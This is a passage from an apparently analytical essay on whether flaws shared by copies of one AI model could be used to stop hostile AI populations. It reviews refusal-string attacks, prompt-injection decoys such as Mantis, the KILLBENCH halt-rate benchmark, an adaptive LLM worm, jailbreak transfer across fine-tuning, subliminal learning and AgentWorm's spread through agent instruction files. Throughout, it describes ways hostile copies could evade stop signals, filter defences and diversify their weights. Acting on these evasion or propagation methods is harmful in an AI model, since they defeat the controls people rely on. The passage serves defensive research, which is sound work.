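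According to *The Refusal String Attack*, a post on TomWikiAssist's blog, the agent fetched the talk page on a schedule, and each time its session ended without an error message. The logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, so the agent's operator first removed its Wikipedia editing task, but that did not help, probably because the agent's stored context already contained the string. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then cleared the context and added a filter that replaces the string before Claude receives it.

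Some days later an editor posted the string again, but this time the agent kept responding and wrote a complaint about the editor's conduct. The Wikipedian reports that an editor searched the public record of the agent's code and found that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026) mentions both postings but not that the first had worked.

The agent also submitted a filter, on by default, to the project that maintains the software it ran on. If the project accepted the filter, other agents using that software would be protected too, without any change to Claude.

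By May 2026 Anthropic had disabled the string, according to Frichette. The repair therefore took about four months, counting from January. This is a poor guide to how fast a hostile population would act, because Anthropic had published the string itself and may have seen little reason to hurry. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* no longer listed the string and recommended passing refused requests to a different Claude model. Hostile copies with access to a second model could do the same whenever an input stopped the first model.

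### Refusals as camouflage for malware

The string has also turned up in malware, and Frichette cites a malware analysis as an example of real attackers using it. If an analyst gave Claude such a file, Claude would refuse, but the malware would still run as usual.

Other malware authors have tried to provoke refusals without it. ESET, a security company, found that a Russia-aligned group had put a request for help building a nuclear weapon into a script it used against a target in Ukraine. The request was in a comment, a part of a program that computers skip, so only a person or an AI reading the code would see it. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware with similar text about nuclear and biological weapons.

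This trick depends on a caution that many companies build into their models, so it might work on several models at once. It is also harder to fix than the Claude string, which is a test feature that Anthropic could switch off. A developer can't remove a model's reluctance to help with nuclear weapons without creating a worse problem. Neither account gives a success rate for the trick, and Schneier notes that conventional malware detection still works against it.

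### Decoys for AI hackers

An AI agent that attacks a computer has to read what the computer sends back, which lets the defender put text into the agent's context. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a defence that uses this channel for prompt injection. Mantis sets up decoy services that look easy to break into. When an agent breaks into one, Mantis replies with added text that a human attacker would not see on the screen. One version leads the agent into an endless maze of fake folders. A more aggressive version gets the agent to give the defender access to the attacker's machine.

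Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three AI hacking agents running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents attacked three practice machines with very simple weaknesses, chosen because easy targets are the hardest to defend. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 134 of 150 runs, or 89%. With it, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis trapped the agent or gained access to its machine in about 95% of runs.

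The agents in the maze never tried to turn back, although a person would soon have noticed that the folders had no end. Mantis did not need to know which model an agent used, because the same general approach worked on both models. When Mantis failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake while trying to break into the decoy and moved on to the machine's real weakness without ever receiving the text.

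Most stopping texts can also be seen by harmless visitors. Mantis solves this problem by showing an agent the text only after the agent breaks into something, which harmless visitors are unlikely to do.

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged that attackers who know about Mantis can adapt, for instance by telling their agents to avoid known decoys or by filtering out the text. They argued that attackers might also have to put people back in charge of their agents, which would make large-scale attacks slower and more expensive. Hostile AI copies would have no human supervisors, but a different model might be able to supervise them. The tests used models from 2024, so current ones may be harder to mislead.

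### How KILLBENCH works

Mantis dealt only with hacking. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) introduced KILLBENCH, which tests whether text on a web page can stop agents engaged in many kinds of harmful work. The benchmark has since been revised to cover newer models.

The test has 550 harmful prompts in eight scenarios. Five of the scenarios (bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation) come from an earlier benchmark called SafeArena. The other three are collecting personal data, writing divisive political content and scanning websites for security weaknesses. Many models would refuse such requests immediately and never reach the page with the stopping text, so Lee and colleagues rewrote each request in ten ways known to get around refusals, such as presenting it as part of a role-play.

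They tried four configurations of agent:

- an ordinary agent that reads web pages as text
- an agent whose instructions warn it in advance to ignore any signal to stop
- an agent that can also see images
- an "uncensored" agent, running on a public model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

The first three configurations each ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. The uncensored model was a version of Qwen3.5.

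There were also four kinds of stopping text. One was a command written by a person and disguised as an official system message. Another was a legal notice that barred automated visitors and cited real computer-crime laws. The third, AutoGuard, came from an automated search that had one language model propose texts, tested them on other models, and kept whichever worked most widely. The last was a string of mostly meaningless characters that an algorithm had adjusted step by step to make a small Llama model refuse.

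### Halt rates

The main measure, shown in the table, is the percentage of agents that stopped as soon as they encountered the text, excluding those that had already refused on their own.

| Agent | Model | Handwritten command | AutoGuard | Legal notice | Optimised characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Grok-4.3 | 89 | 74 | 28 | 5 |
| Ordinary | GPT-5.2 | 97 | 83 | 73 | 11 |
| Ordinary | Gemma 4 | 20 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
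| Ordinary | Qwen3.6 | 45 | 48 | 14 | 2 |
| Warned to ignore stop signals | Grok-4.3 | 6 | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| Warned to ignore stop signals | GPT-5.2 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 7 |
| Warned to ignore stop signals | Gemma 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warned to ignore stop signals | Qwen3.6 | 4 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Sees images | Grok-4.3 | 98 | 98 | 64 | 6 |
| Sees images | GPT-5.2 | 92 | 91 | 37 | 7 |
| Sees images | Gemma 4 | 17 | 26 | 14 | 1 |
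| Sees images | Qwen3.6 | 76 | 65 | 32 | 3 |
| Uncensored | Qwen3.5 version | 36 | 39 | 0 | 0 |

Success depended strongly on the model. Averaged over all the texts and configurations, GPT-5.2 stopped about five times as often as Gemma 4 (46% against 9%). In a mixed population, a given text would stop some agents but not others. With a million copies of one model, success would depend on whether that model responded like Grok-4.3 or like Gemma 4.

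Only a fifth of the ordinary Gemma 4 agents stopped, even though they all had the same weights and received the same command. The software added very little randomness to their choices, so most of the variation probably came from differences between their tasks.

The second configuration poses the biggest problem for the argument from shared flaws. An instruction to ignore stop signals reduced the handwritten command's success with Grok-4.3 from 89% to 6%. The instruction was part of the agent's context and required no retraining. Hostile copies could give themselves the same instruction within seconds of learning that texts can stop them, or before anyone had used such a text.

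A hostile AI might also resemble the uncensored agent, which had been altered to remove its reluctance to do harm. The legal notice had almost no effect on that agent, presumably because the alteration had also removed the respect for the law that the notice relies on. The command and AutoGuard still stopped more than a third of the runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the alteration changed how the model responds to its user's requests but not how it treats text on a web page, which can still pass for a message from the developer.

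But AutoGuard's 39% is less impressive than it looks, because the search that produced it had used the three newly written scenarios. In four of the scenarios the search had not used (bias, cybercrime, harassment and illegal activity), AutoGuard immediately stopped the uncensored agent in only 6% of runs. In about another 31%, the agent stopped after completing part of the harmful task. The handwritten command stopped the agent immediately in 28% of runs in the same scenarios, so a simple text may work better on unfamiliar tasks than one refined on particular examples.

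The optimised characters did badly everywhere. Lee and colleagues checked whether this was because they had optimised the characters on Llama and then used them on other models. Even on Llama, in the setting used for optimisation, the characters stopped only 14% of runs. That fell to about 2% when the scenarios changed and 3% when the model changed. Attacks of this type also require access to the model's weights.

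The halt rates probably overstate how much difference the texts made. With no stopping text, Qwen3.6 continued its harmful task to the end in 60.5% of runs. With AutoGuard, the ordinary Qwen3.6 agent did so in 42%, and this drop of 18.5 percentage points is much smaller than the 48% halt rate might suggest. For Grok-4.3, the figure fell from 93% to 23%, so the text does seem to have caused most of its halts. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once and did not check whether the agents that kept going achieved anything harmful.

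### Harmless agents stopped too

As a control, Lee and colleagues put the same four texts in front of GPT-5.2 agents doing 250 harmless tasks.

| Text | Harmful runs stopped at once | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 79% |
| Handwritten command | 53% | 1% |
| AutoGuard | 50% | 22% |
| Legal notice | 32% | 2% |
| Optimised characters | 6% | 48% |

(The harmful runs are an average over GPT-5.2's three configurations, and they include runs in which the agent refused before it saw the text.)

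Every text stopped some harmless agents. Among the texts that worked reasonably well, AutoGuard did the least damage, but it still reduced the harmless agents' successes by nearly three-quarters. The legal notice barred all automated visitors, so the harmless agents that left were complying with it. Lee and colleagues concluded that the texts mostly stop any agent that reads them.

In a conflict with hostile AI copies, people may already depend on AI agents for hospitals, power supplies and their own defence, and many of those agents could be running on the same model as the hostile ones. A text that stopped the hostile copies would stop these agents too, unless their operators had filtered it out beforehand. The operators would then have to keep the filter secret from the hostile copies, which might be very good at discovering such secrets.

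Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by placing the text only where harm is most likely, such as on payment pages. Mantis goes further and uses the text only after an agent has broken into something. Both methods depend on choosing the right place for the text, because it affects harmless agents as well as harmful ones.

### Guaranteed delivery

KILLBENCH tests only whether agents obey the stopping text once they receive it. To separate this from whether the text reaches them, the researchers inserted it into the second web page of each run and used software that was certain to pass it on. Every agent that had not already refused therefore received it.

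The share of a real population that a text would stop can be estimated by multiplying the share of agents that encounter it by the share of those that halt. AutoGuard stopped 74% of the ordinary Grok-4.3 agents that encountered it, so if a tenth of a population opened a page containing its text, about 7% of the population would stop. Some agents that open the page might still not receive the text, because agents differ in how they convert pages to text and how much they keep in context. Aphyr's trouble with stored pages is an example.

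KILLBENCH is therefore good evidence, though only for some models, for the second premise of the argument from shared flaws, that an input which makes one copy fail tends to make others fail. It assumes the fourth premise, about delivery. It doesn't test the fifth, about repair, because the agents couldn't warn one another or change their software.

### A worm run by copies of one model

The nearest laboratory case of a hostile population of copies is a computer worm built in a June 2026 experiment and described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). Its copies all used the same small language model, which anyone can download, with its weights unchanged. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the weaknesses they exploited would stop them. The copies of this worm studied each machine they encountered and worked out how to attack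 it.

The researchers released the worm 15 times in a closed network of 33 machines. After seven days it was running on an average of 20.4 of them (62%). It took about five days to reach half the network, much longer than a traditional worm takes, because the model had to make hundreds of decisions about each machine.

Only 44% of individual copies' attempts to take over a machine succeeded. Most of the failures came from faulty code, a typical weakness of a small model. Every copy had this weakness, but it did not stop the population, because when one copy failed, another tried the same machine and made different choices, and eventually one often succeeded. A shared tendency to make mistakes does little harm to a population that can keep trying, unless the mistakes coincide.

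The worm also had no central point of failure. Copies on machines too weak to run the model sent their queries to copies on stronger machines, and could switch to another if one became unavailable. Because the worm did not depend on a commercial AI service, no company could cut off its access, and a feature like the Claude refusal string would have been useless against it.

However, Guan and colleagues partly simulated the worm's independence. To save equipment, they ran the model for all the copies on shared chips in their laboratory. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a captured machine and started a working copy there in 22 of 32 attempts.

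These experiments did not test whether a shared flaw could be used against the worm. The machines had no active defences, and nothing in the network was designed to mislead or stop the copies. It is therefore unknown whether a stopping text would have worked on this model, or how quickly the worm would have recovered.

Delivery might have been easier than in most of the cases so far, since each copy had to read replies from the machines it was attacking. Defenders could have put a stopping text into those replies, as Mantis does. They might not have needed to stop every copy either. Suppose that each copy produces *R* new copies on average, and that the text permanently stops a fraction *q* of copies before they reproduce. The worm will die out if

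*R*(1 − *q*) < 1

In the experiment, one initial copy led to about 20 others over roughly five generations, which corresponds to an *R* of about 1.5. Stopping a little over a third of the copies would have been enough to end the spread, and the two best texts in KILLBENCH stopped 36% and 39% of uncensored agents. But the network was so small that the copies were running out of targets. In a larger one, *R* might be 3 or 10, and a text would have to stop 67% or 90% of the copies.

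Several features of the worm would have made it harder to stop than the agents in KILLBENCH. Its software often summarised a machine's replies before the model saw them, which could have removed the text meant to stop it. It also split each decision across several requests to the model and changed its approach after repeated failures, so a single refusal might have counted as another failed attempt. Copies sometimes rewrote their own code after an attempt failed, so a copy might also have added a filter like the one that protected the Wikipedia agent, without an operator first finding the problem.

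Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network so others can try defences in it. Researchers could then compare how far the worm spreads with and without a stopping text in the machines' replies.

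## Whether altered copies keep the same flaws

Copies that knew they shared a flaw could try to escape it by making themselves different from one another. The easiest change is to add a new instruction, which made most stopping texts in KILLBENCH far less effective. But an instruction protects only against dangers its writer has thought of. To get rid of flaws they had not yet discovered, the copies would have to change their weights and hope that the flaws disappeared. They could fine-tune each copy differently, which takes little computing, or train entirely new models, which takes far more.

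### Counting the inputs an attacker needs

In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues measure how different the models in a pool are by how hard it is to break them together. Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of distinct inputs needed to break at least a chosen fraction of the models, divided by the number of models in the pool. A model counts as broken if any one of the inputs works on it. If no set of inputs breaks enough models, the robustness is 1.

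Suppose that a pool has six models and that only three inputs work on any of them:

- Input P breaks models 2, 3, 4 and 5.
- Input Q breaks models 1, 2 and 3.
- Input R breaks models 4, 5 and 6.

P alone breaks two-thirds of the pool, so the robustness at that level is 1/6, or about 0.17. Breaking all six models takes both Q and R, so the robustness at that level is 2/6, or about 0.33. Attackers don't need to know which model has which weakness, because they can send every input to every model.

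Finding the smallest set of inputs is impractical for large pools, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a shortcut. They search for one input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. In the example, the shortcut would select P first and then need both Q and R, using three inputs instead of two. It can make a pool look more robust than it is, but never less robust.

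Exact copies with the same context have the lowest possible robustness, 1/*M*. The definition assumes fixed decoding, so a model always gives the same response to the same text. The copies therefore all respond identically, and an input that breaks one breaks them all, which means one input is enough to break any fraction of the pool. Random sampling and different contexts would raise the robustness.

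For people fighting hostile copies, the number of inputs they have to find matters more than the ratio of inputs to copies. If a million copies ran on four models with no flaws in common, their robustness would be only 0.000004, but people would have to find four inputs instead of one.

### Image classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first trained and tested three pools of 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. In the low-diversity pool, the programs differed only in their random starting weights. In the medium pool, they also differed in their training data and in some details of the training method. The high-diversity pool added differences in architecture, with 16 convolutional networks of several designs and four simpler networks. The programs were about equally accurate, with averages between 98.0% and 99.2%.

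An attack could change each pixel slightly, and it succeeded if a program's answer changed. The high-diversity pool was much more robust than the other two when each pixel could change by at most 5% of the range from black to white, and it remained more robust when larger changes were allowed. Retraining from a new random start, or on a different selection of the same data, therefore seems to help less than changing the design.

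However, the measure does not fully separate diversity from individual strength. A pool whose members are each hard to fool will also score high, and convolutional networks may be harder to fool than the simpler networks.

A second experiment partly avoids this problem by following the same 20 programs over time. The researchers trained every program in the high-diversity pool on 240,000 images of digits labelled by a single teacher. Individual programs did not become noticeably easier to fool, but attackers needed fewer distinct inputs to break 85% of the pool. The programs acquired shared weaknesses even though they kept their different architectures.

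### Language models with a common teacher

Developers often distil language models from a few leading ones, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues repeated the experiment with two pools of models. The first contained five Qwen models and one Llama model, each with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The second contained eight models from five developers, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and three Qwen3 models. All are small compared with leading models.

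The researchers compared each pool before distillation, after training on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and after further training on outputs from Claude. The attacks added text to 100 harmful requests, and an attack succeeded if a model gave a harmful answer. The table shows the average number of inputs needed.

| Pool | Share to break | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After further training on Claude outputs |
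|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | All | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models | Half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models | All | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models | Half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

It is unclear which version of Claude produced the outputs, because Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues name Opus 4.6 in their main results but Opus 4.5 in their introduction and description of the models.

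Using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher cut the number of inputs needed for the eight models by a quarter but barely changed it for the six. Using the Claude outputs instead cut the number substantially for the six and only slightly for the eight. By the end, a single input was nearly always enough to break half of the six.

A common teacher may not be the only cause. Some models answer a harmful request without any attack, and these count as already broken. If distillation made the models less cautious, attackers would need fewer inputs even if the models shared no new weakness. Also, if the search never broke enough models on a request, that request counts as though each model needed its own input, so some of the higher figures partly reflect failed searches.

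A third pool, of ten very small models, provides some evidence against this explanation. During training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the pool's systemic robustness (for breaking 85% of the pool) fell by 15.0%, while the robustness of individual models fell by only 5.3%. Individual weakness therefore does not seem to explain most of the pool's decline. A test in which each model learned from a different teacher would be more conclusive.

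For a population of AI copies that wants to become diverse, the most convenient training data would be its own output. If all the new models learned from that output, they might lose some of the diversity that their different designs had given them.

### Attacks that survive fine-tuning

Hostile copies would find it much easier to fine-tune the weights they already had than to build new models. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks found on a base model still work on its fine-tuned versions. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to answer harmful requests despite its training to refuse them. The researchers fine-tuned each of eight public models on five datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. Their simulated attacker had the base model's weights but could not send any trial messages to the fine-tuned version under attack.

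A standard search method succeeded 50% of the time, on average, when it could work directly on the fine-tuned model, and 22% of the time when it had only the base model to work on. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore made that method much less dangerous. But Tan and colleagues also designed a method that looks for inputs likely to keep working after fine-tuning, and it succeeded 76% of the time. This method needs other fine-tuned versions of the same base model, which attackers who have the base model can make themselves.

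Other changes to the weights made little difference. Rounding them to save memory and fine-tuning through a small set of added weights both left the success rate almost unchanged. Further training on human preferences lowered it from 75% to 67%.

Inputs found on an unrelated base model usually did worse, though many combinations of models still gave success rates above 60%. The results varied considerably with the model the attacker used to find the inputs. Those found on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 worked on other model families only about 37% of the time.

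Tan and colleagues also found a defence that hostile copies might be able to use. Before fine-tuning, the defender secretly reorders and rescales the base model's weights without changing its responses. Across four model families, this reduced the new method's average success rate from 75% to 25%, while the best existing defence reduced it only to 59%. This is surprising because, before fine-tuning, any input that breaks the original model must also break the rearranged one. The rearrangement presumably makes fine-tuning change the model differently. The researchers concede that someone who obtained the protected weights might be able to work out the secret.

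If this defence works for larger models, copies could give each specialised group its own secret arrangement. This would take far fewer resources than designing new models, and it would weaken attacks prepared with an old copy of the weights. The remaining 25% would still be a serious weakness in a population of millions.

These experiments tested only jailbreaks, which overcome a model's training to refuse, and hostile copies may no longer have such training. People would instead need inputs that stop or mislead the copies, and those might keep working after fine-tuning more or less often than jailbreaks do. The fine-tuning in these tests was also not intended to remove flaws. Copies that knew about a particular attack could train against it, as KataGo's developer did, and would probably do better against that attack than against unknown ones.

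### Different models with the same wrong answers

New models might have the old flaws even if they weren't distilled from the same teacher. Like the students who wrote programs for Knight and Leveson, developers working separately can produce systems that make the same mistakes. Two papers from 2025 measured this on multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. If a question has three wrong options and each model picks one at random, they will match a third of the time. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues used the probabilities that two models gave to each answer to measure their agreement, then compared it with the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. By both measures, the models agreed more than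 the baseline predicted.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such results depend heavily on the baseline. (Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues.) Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so their results should match on 68%. Now suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each model gets 60% of the hard ones right. Each still scores 80% overall, but their results will match on 76% of questions even if their errors on the hard ones are independent. A researcher who ignored difficulty would interpret the extra eight points as a sign of monoculture.

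The three researchers reanalysed two large collections of test results, covering 72 and 451 models, using a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative.

This correction can also hide real monoculture. With these data, a question's difficulty can be estimated only from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the correction will attribute the shared errors to difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors appeared nearly unrelated. As they added models from other companies, the correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of errors look independent.

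In the larger collection, which consisted mostly of open models, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their skill at particular subjects. Jo and colleagues still take this as evidence of some real monoculture. The researchers drew no such conclusion about the smaller collection, whose models may have been too similar for anyone to tell.

The objection is weaker against systemic adversarial robustness, which does not use a baseline for independence. An input that breaks every model in a pool is useful to an attacker whether it works because the models share an ancestor or because the task is hard for all models. The measure still depends on the choice of models and requests, and on how well the researchers search for attacks.

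### Which differences predict separate failures

A population of AIs that wanted to avoid failing together would need to know which kinds of difference help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts to measure how much each of the 703 possible pairs differed. They then checked whether the more different pairs made fewer identical mistakes on ten unrelated tests.

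One of their measures compared the meanings of the answers. The other used a compression program, which shortens a text by exploiting its repeated patterns. Let C(x) and C(y) be the compressed lengths of two answers, and C(xy) the compressed length of the two joined together. The distance between them is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If two answers compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 2,000 together, the program has found no common patterns and the distance is 1. If they compress to 1,500 together, the distance is 0.5. Tieman and Markou then adjusted for how often each character appears, so that the result would reflect the order in which a model arranges its text.

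They partly anticipated the objection about difficulty. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely two wrong answers to a given question were to match, and counted only agreement above that level. That estimate still depends on which models are in the group.

Pairs of models that were further apart by the compression measure made fewer identical mistakes. The average correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten tests, but six of the results were individually too uncertain to rule out zero. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer identical mistakes when the researchers controlled only for accuracy.

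The correlation of −0.216 is weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation that remains after the adjustments. Still, excess agreement on wrong answers was 48% lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar ones. Choosing models that write differently may therefore reduce joint failures, but even the most different pairs in this group made identical mistakes more often than expected from the baseline.

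### One software flaw in 121

A result from November 2026 seems to suggest that leading models are much less alike. Echo, which sells software security services, had three models search the same code for vulnerabilities: Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), an Echo press release on IT Business Net, reports that they produced 446 initial findings. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms and other unsuitable findings, 121 distinct potential flaws remained. Only one of these was found by all three models, 20 were found by two models, and each of the other 100 was found by just one.

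Mitchell (2026) explains in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the code consisted of two Java libraries and a JavaScript package, which Echo has not named because their maintainers need time to repair them. Echo has a commercial interest in the result, since one of its products runs several models to find flaws.

The study concerns flaws in software that the models examined, not flaws in the models themselves. It is still relevant because overlooking a flaw is a kind of blind spot. If three models overlook different flaws, a mixed population of AI systems could check its own software more thoroughly than copies of one model could.

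However, the low overlap does not prove that the models have different blind spots. If the code contained 288 potential flaws and each model independently had a one-in-six chance of finding each one, then on average 100 flaws would turn up in only one search, 20 in two and 1.3 in all three. Echo found almost exactly these numbers. Three searches by the same model could also produce them if its results varied enough between attempts.

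Repeated runs of the same model can give different results. In a test in Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, Qwen 3.6 examined the same code eight times. It matched the best models six times, did slightly worse once and returned an empty answer once. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 known vulnerabilities. It argues that variation between runs can help, because separate attempts may follow different leads. A fair test of diversity would compare the overlap between models with the overlap between repeated runs of one model.

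If most of the variation comes from chance, hostile copies could search their software thoroughly by running the same model many times, without needing different weights. But if the model can never recognise a certain flaw, repeated runs would not find it, and a different model might.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even if copies became different, they could become more alike again by training on one another's work. Language models can pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers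 and fine-tune another copy, the student, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

The likely reason is that the teacher and the student start with the same weights. The change that makes the teacher prefer owls also makes it slightly more likely to produce certain numbers. When the student learns to produce the same numbers, the easiest adjustment to its weights is similar to the one that would make it prefer owls. In a model with different weights, the same numbers would not correspond to the same preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation. It represents a trait as a direction in a model's internal activity, and its experiments found that a direction taken from one model was best at predicting text from that same model.

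Filtering training data by meaning does not reliably stop one model from passing its traits to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal paraphrased ordinary text. Students trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal. Their preference increased even when the text explicitly expressed dislike of the animal.

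In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much the effect depends on what the two models have in common. They mostly used Pythia, a set of small research models with versions that differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. In the table, a run counts as a success if the student's preference for the animal became stronger than that of every comparison student, whose teacher had no such preference. By chance, the success rate would seldom exceed about 5%.

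| How teacher and student differed | Successful runs | Median rise in preference among successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred between all these kinds of model, so it does not require identical weights, but it was far stronger between exact copies. Part of the effect came from how often each number appeared in the teacher's lists. When Tang and colleagues replaced those lists with numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies, the new lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo, another family of research models.

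Researchers have disagreed about whether the effect depends on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, but Feng and colleagues found that LoRA strengthens the effect and is not necessary for it. After training on about 26,000 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student with the smallest possible set of added weights named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all free to change. The second student could also acquire the preference if it trained on far more data. Tang and colleagues also observed the effect without LoRA.

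Copies that specialised would be especially prone to this effect, since they would all descend from the same weights and LoRA is one of the cheapest ways to fine-tune them. If one group trained on another's reports or code, it might acquire habits that neither group could detect in the data. People with the original weights could exploit this by giving a copy some trait and publishing harmless-looking text that it had written. Hostile copies that trained on the text might then acquire the trait.

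These experiments mostly used simple preferences, such as a favourite animal. They did not test whether a weakness to a particular adversarial input can spread in the same way. Researchers could test this by making one copy vulnerable to a harmless trigger phrase, training a second copy on lists of numbers the first one generates, and checking whether the phrase also works on the second.

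## Ideas and habits that spread between agents

Training on one another's output changes copies slowly, but copies that work together also exchange messages, read the same files and build on one another's code. A harmful idea could spread through those channels within minutes. This matters for the fourth premise of the argument from shared flaws, which concerns delivery, because if an idea spreads by itself, people have to get it to only one copy.

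### The reproduction number

*R*, the average number of new copies that each copy of the laboratory worm produced, is what epidemiologists call a reproduction number. For agents that pass on text, Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, define it as

*R* = *k* × *p*

where *k* is the number of agents that read a message and *p* is the chance that a reader both accepts the message and passes it on. Suppose that an infected agent reaches three others and *p* is 20%. *R* is then 0.6, so 100 infected agents lead to 60 more, then 36, then about 22, and the idea dies out. If each agent posts on a channel with ten readers, *R* is 2 at the same 20%, and the numbers grow to 200, 400 and 800. A wide audience therefore makes up for a low chance per reader. With ten readers, anything above 10% is enough.

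The formula assumes that infected agents act independently and that uninfected agents remain plentiful. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that real fleets break these assumptions, since agents share servers and login credentials and defenders adapt. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that shared causes of failure shift the threshold, so researchers must estimate *R* separately for each deployment. Identical copies are an extreme case, since their *p* could be close to 1 for one message and close to 0 for the next. An average over many messages would hide this variation.

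Agents that all read the same source can also fail together without any contagion. Wang and Saxena measured how three language models trade after a fake news headline, then simulated a market of agents that traded the same way as the models. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, even when the agents were a mixture of all three models. When the 400 agents traded at different intervals instead of on a common cycle, the market crashed in only 13% of runs, because their orders no longer arrived together.

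### AgentWorm

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm to attack OpenClaw and estimated its *R*. OpenClaw is open-source software for running personal AI agents, with more than 40,000 active installations. The worm persuades an agent to copy it into a file of standing instructions, which the agent reads at the start of every session. The agent then carries out the worm's task and passes the worm to other agents it meets. The researchers counted a trial as a success only if the agent stored the worm, ran its task after a restart and passed the worm on.

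The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. Zhang and colleagues assumed that each agent has five contacts per cycle. *R* is then 4.2 (5 × 0.84) for the most susceptible model, Minimax-M2.5, and 2.0 (5 × 0.40) for the most resistant, Kimi-K2.5.

These success rates are for up to three attempts per target, with up to eight conversation turns in each attempt. The table also shows what *R* would be if the worm had only one attempt per target.

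| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | *R* with one attempt | *R* with three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 1.1 | 2.0 |

With a single attempt, the worm would barely sustain itself among Kimi-K2.5 agents. But the table may understate the spread, because some agents passed the worm on without running its task, and those trials counted as failures.

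Zhang and colleagues also used small experiments to project how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents. In their projections, the infected share settles at 95–97% if operators clean 5% of the infected agents in each cycle, and at 37–58% if they clean half. The longest chains they tested had five steps, and they assumed five contacts per cycle. When agents passed the worm on in their own words, it travelled three steps on average, because the wording became vaguer each time. The researchers expect slower spread on real channels, where other messages compete for attention and people may notice something odd.

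### Mind viruses in a team and along a chain

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines ideas that make an agent pass them on, using two settings. The four researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

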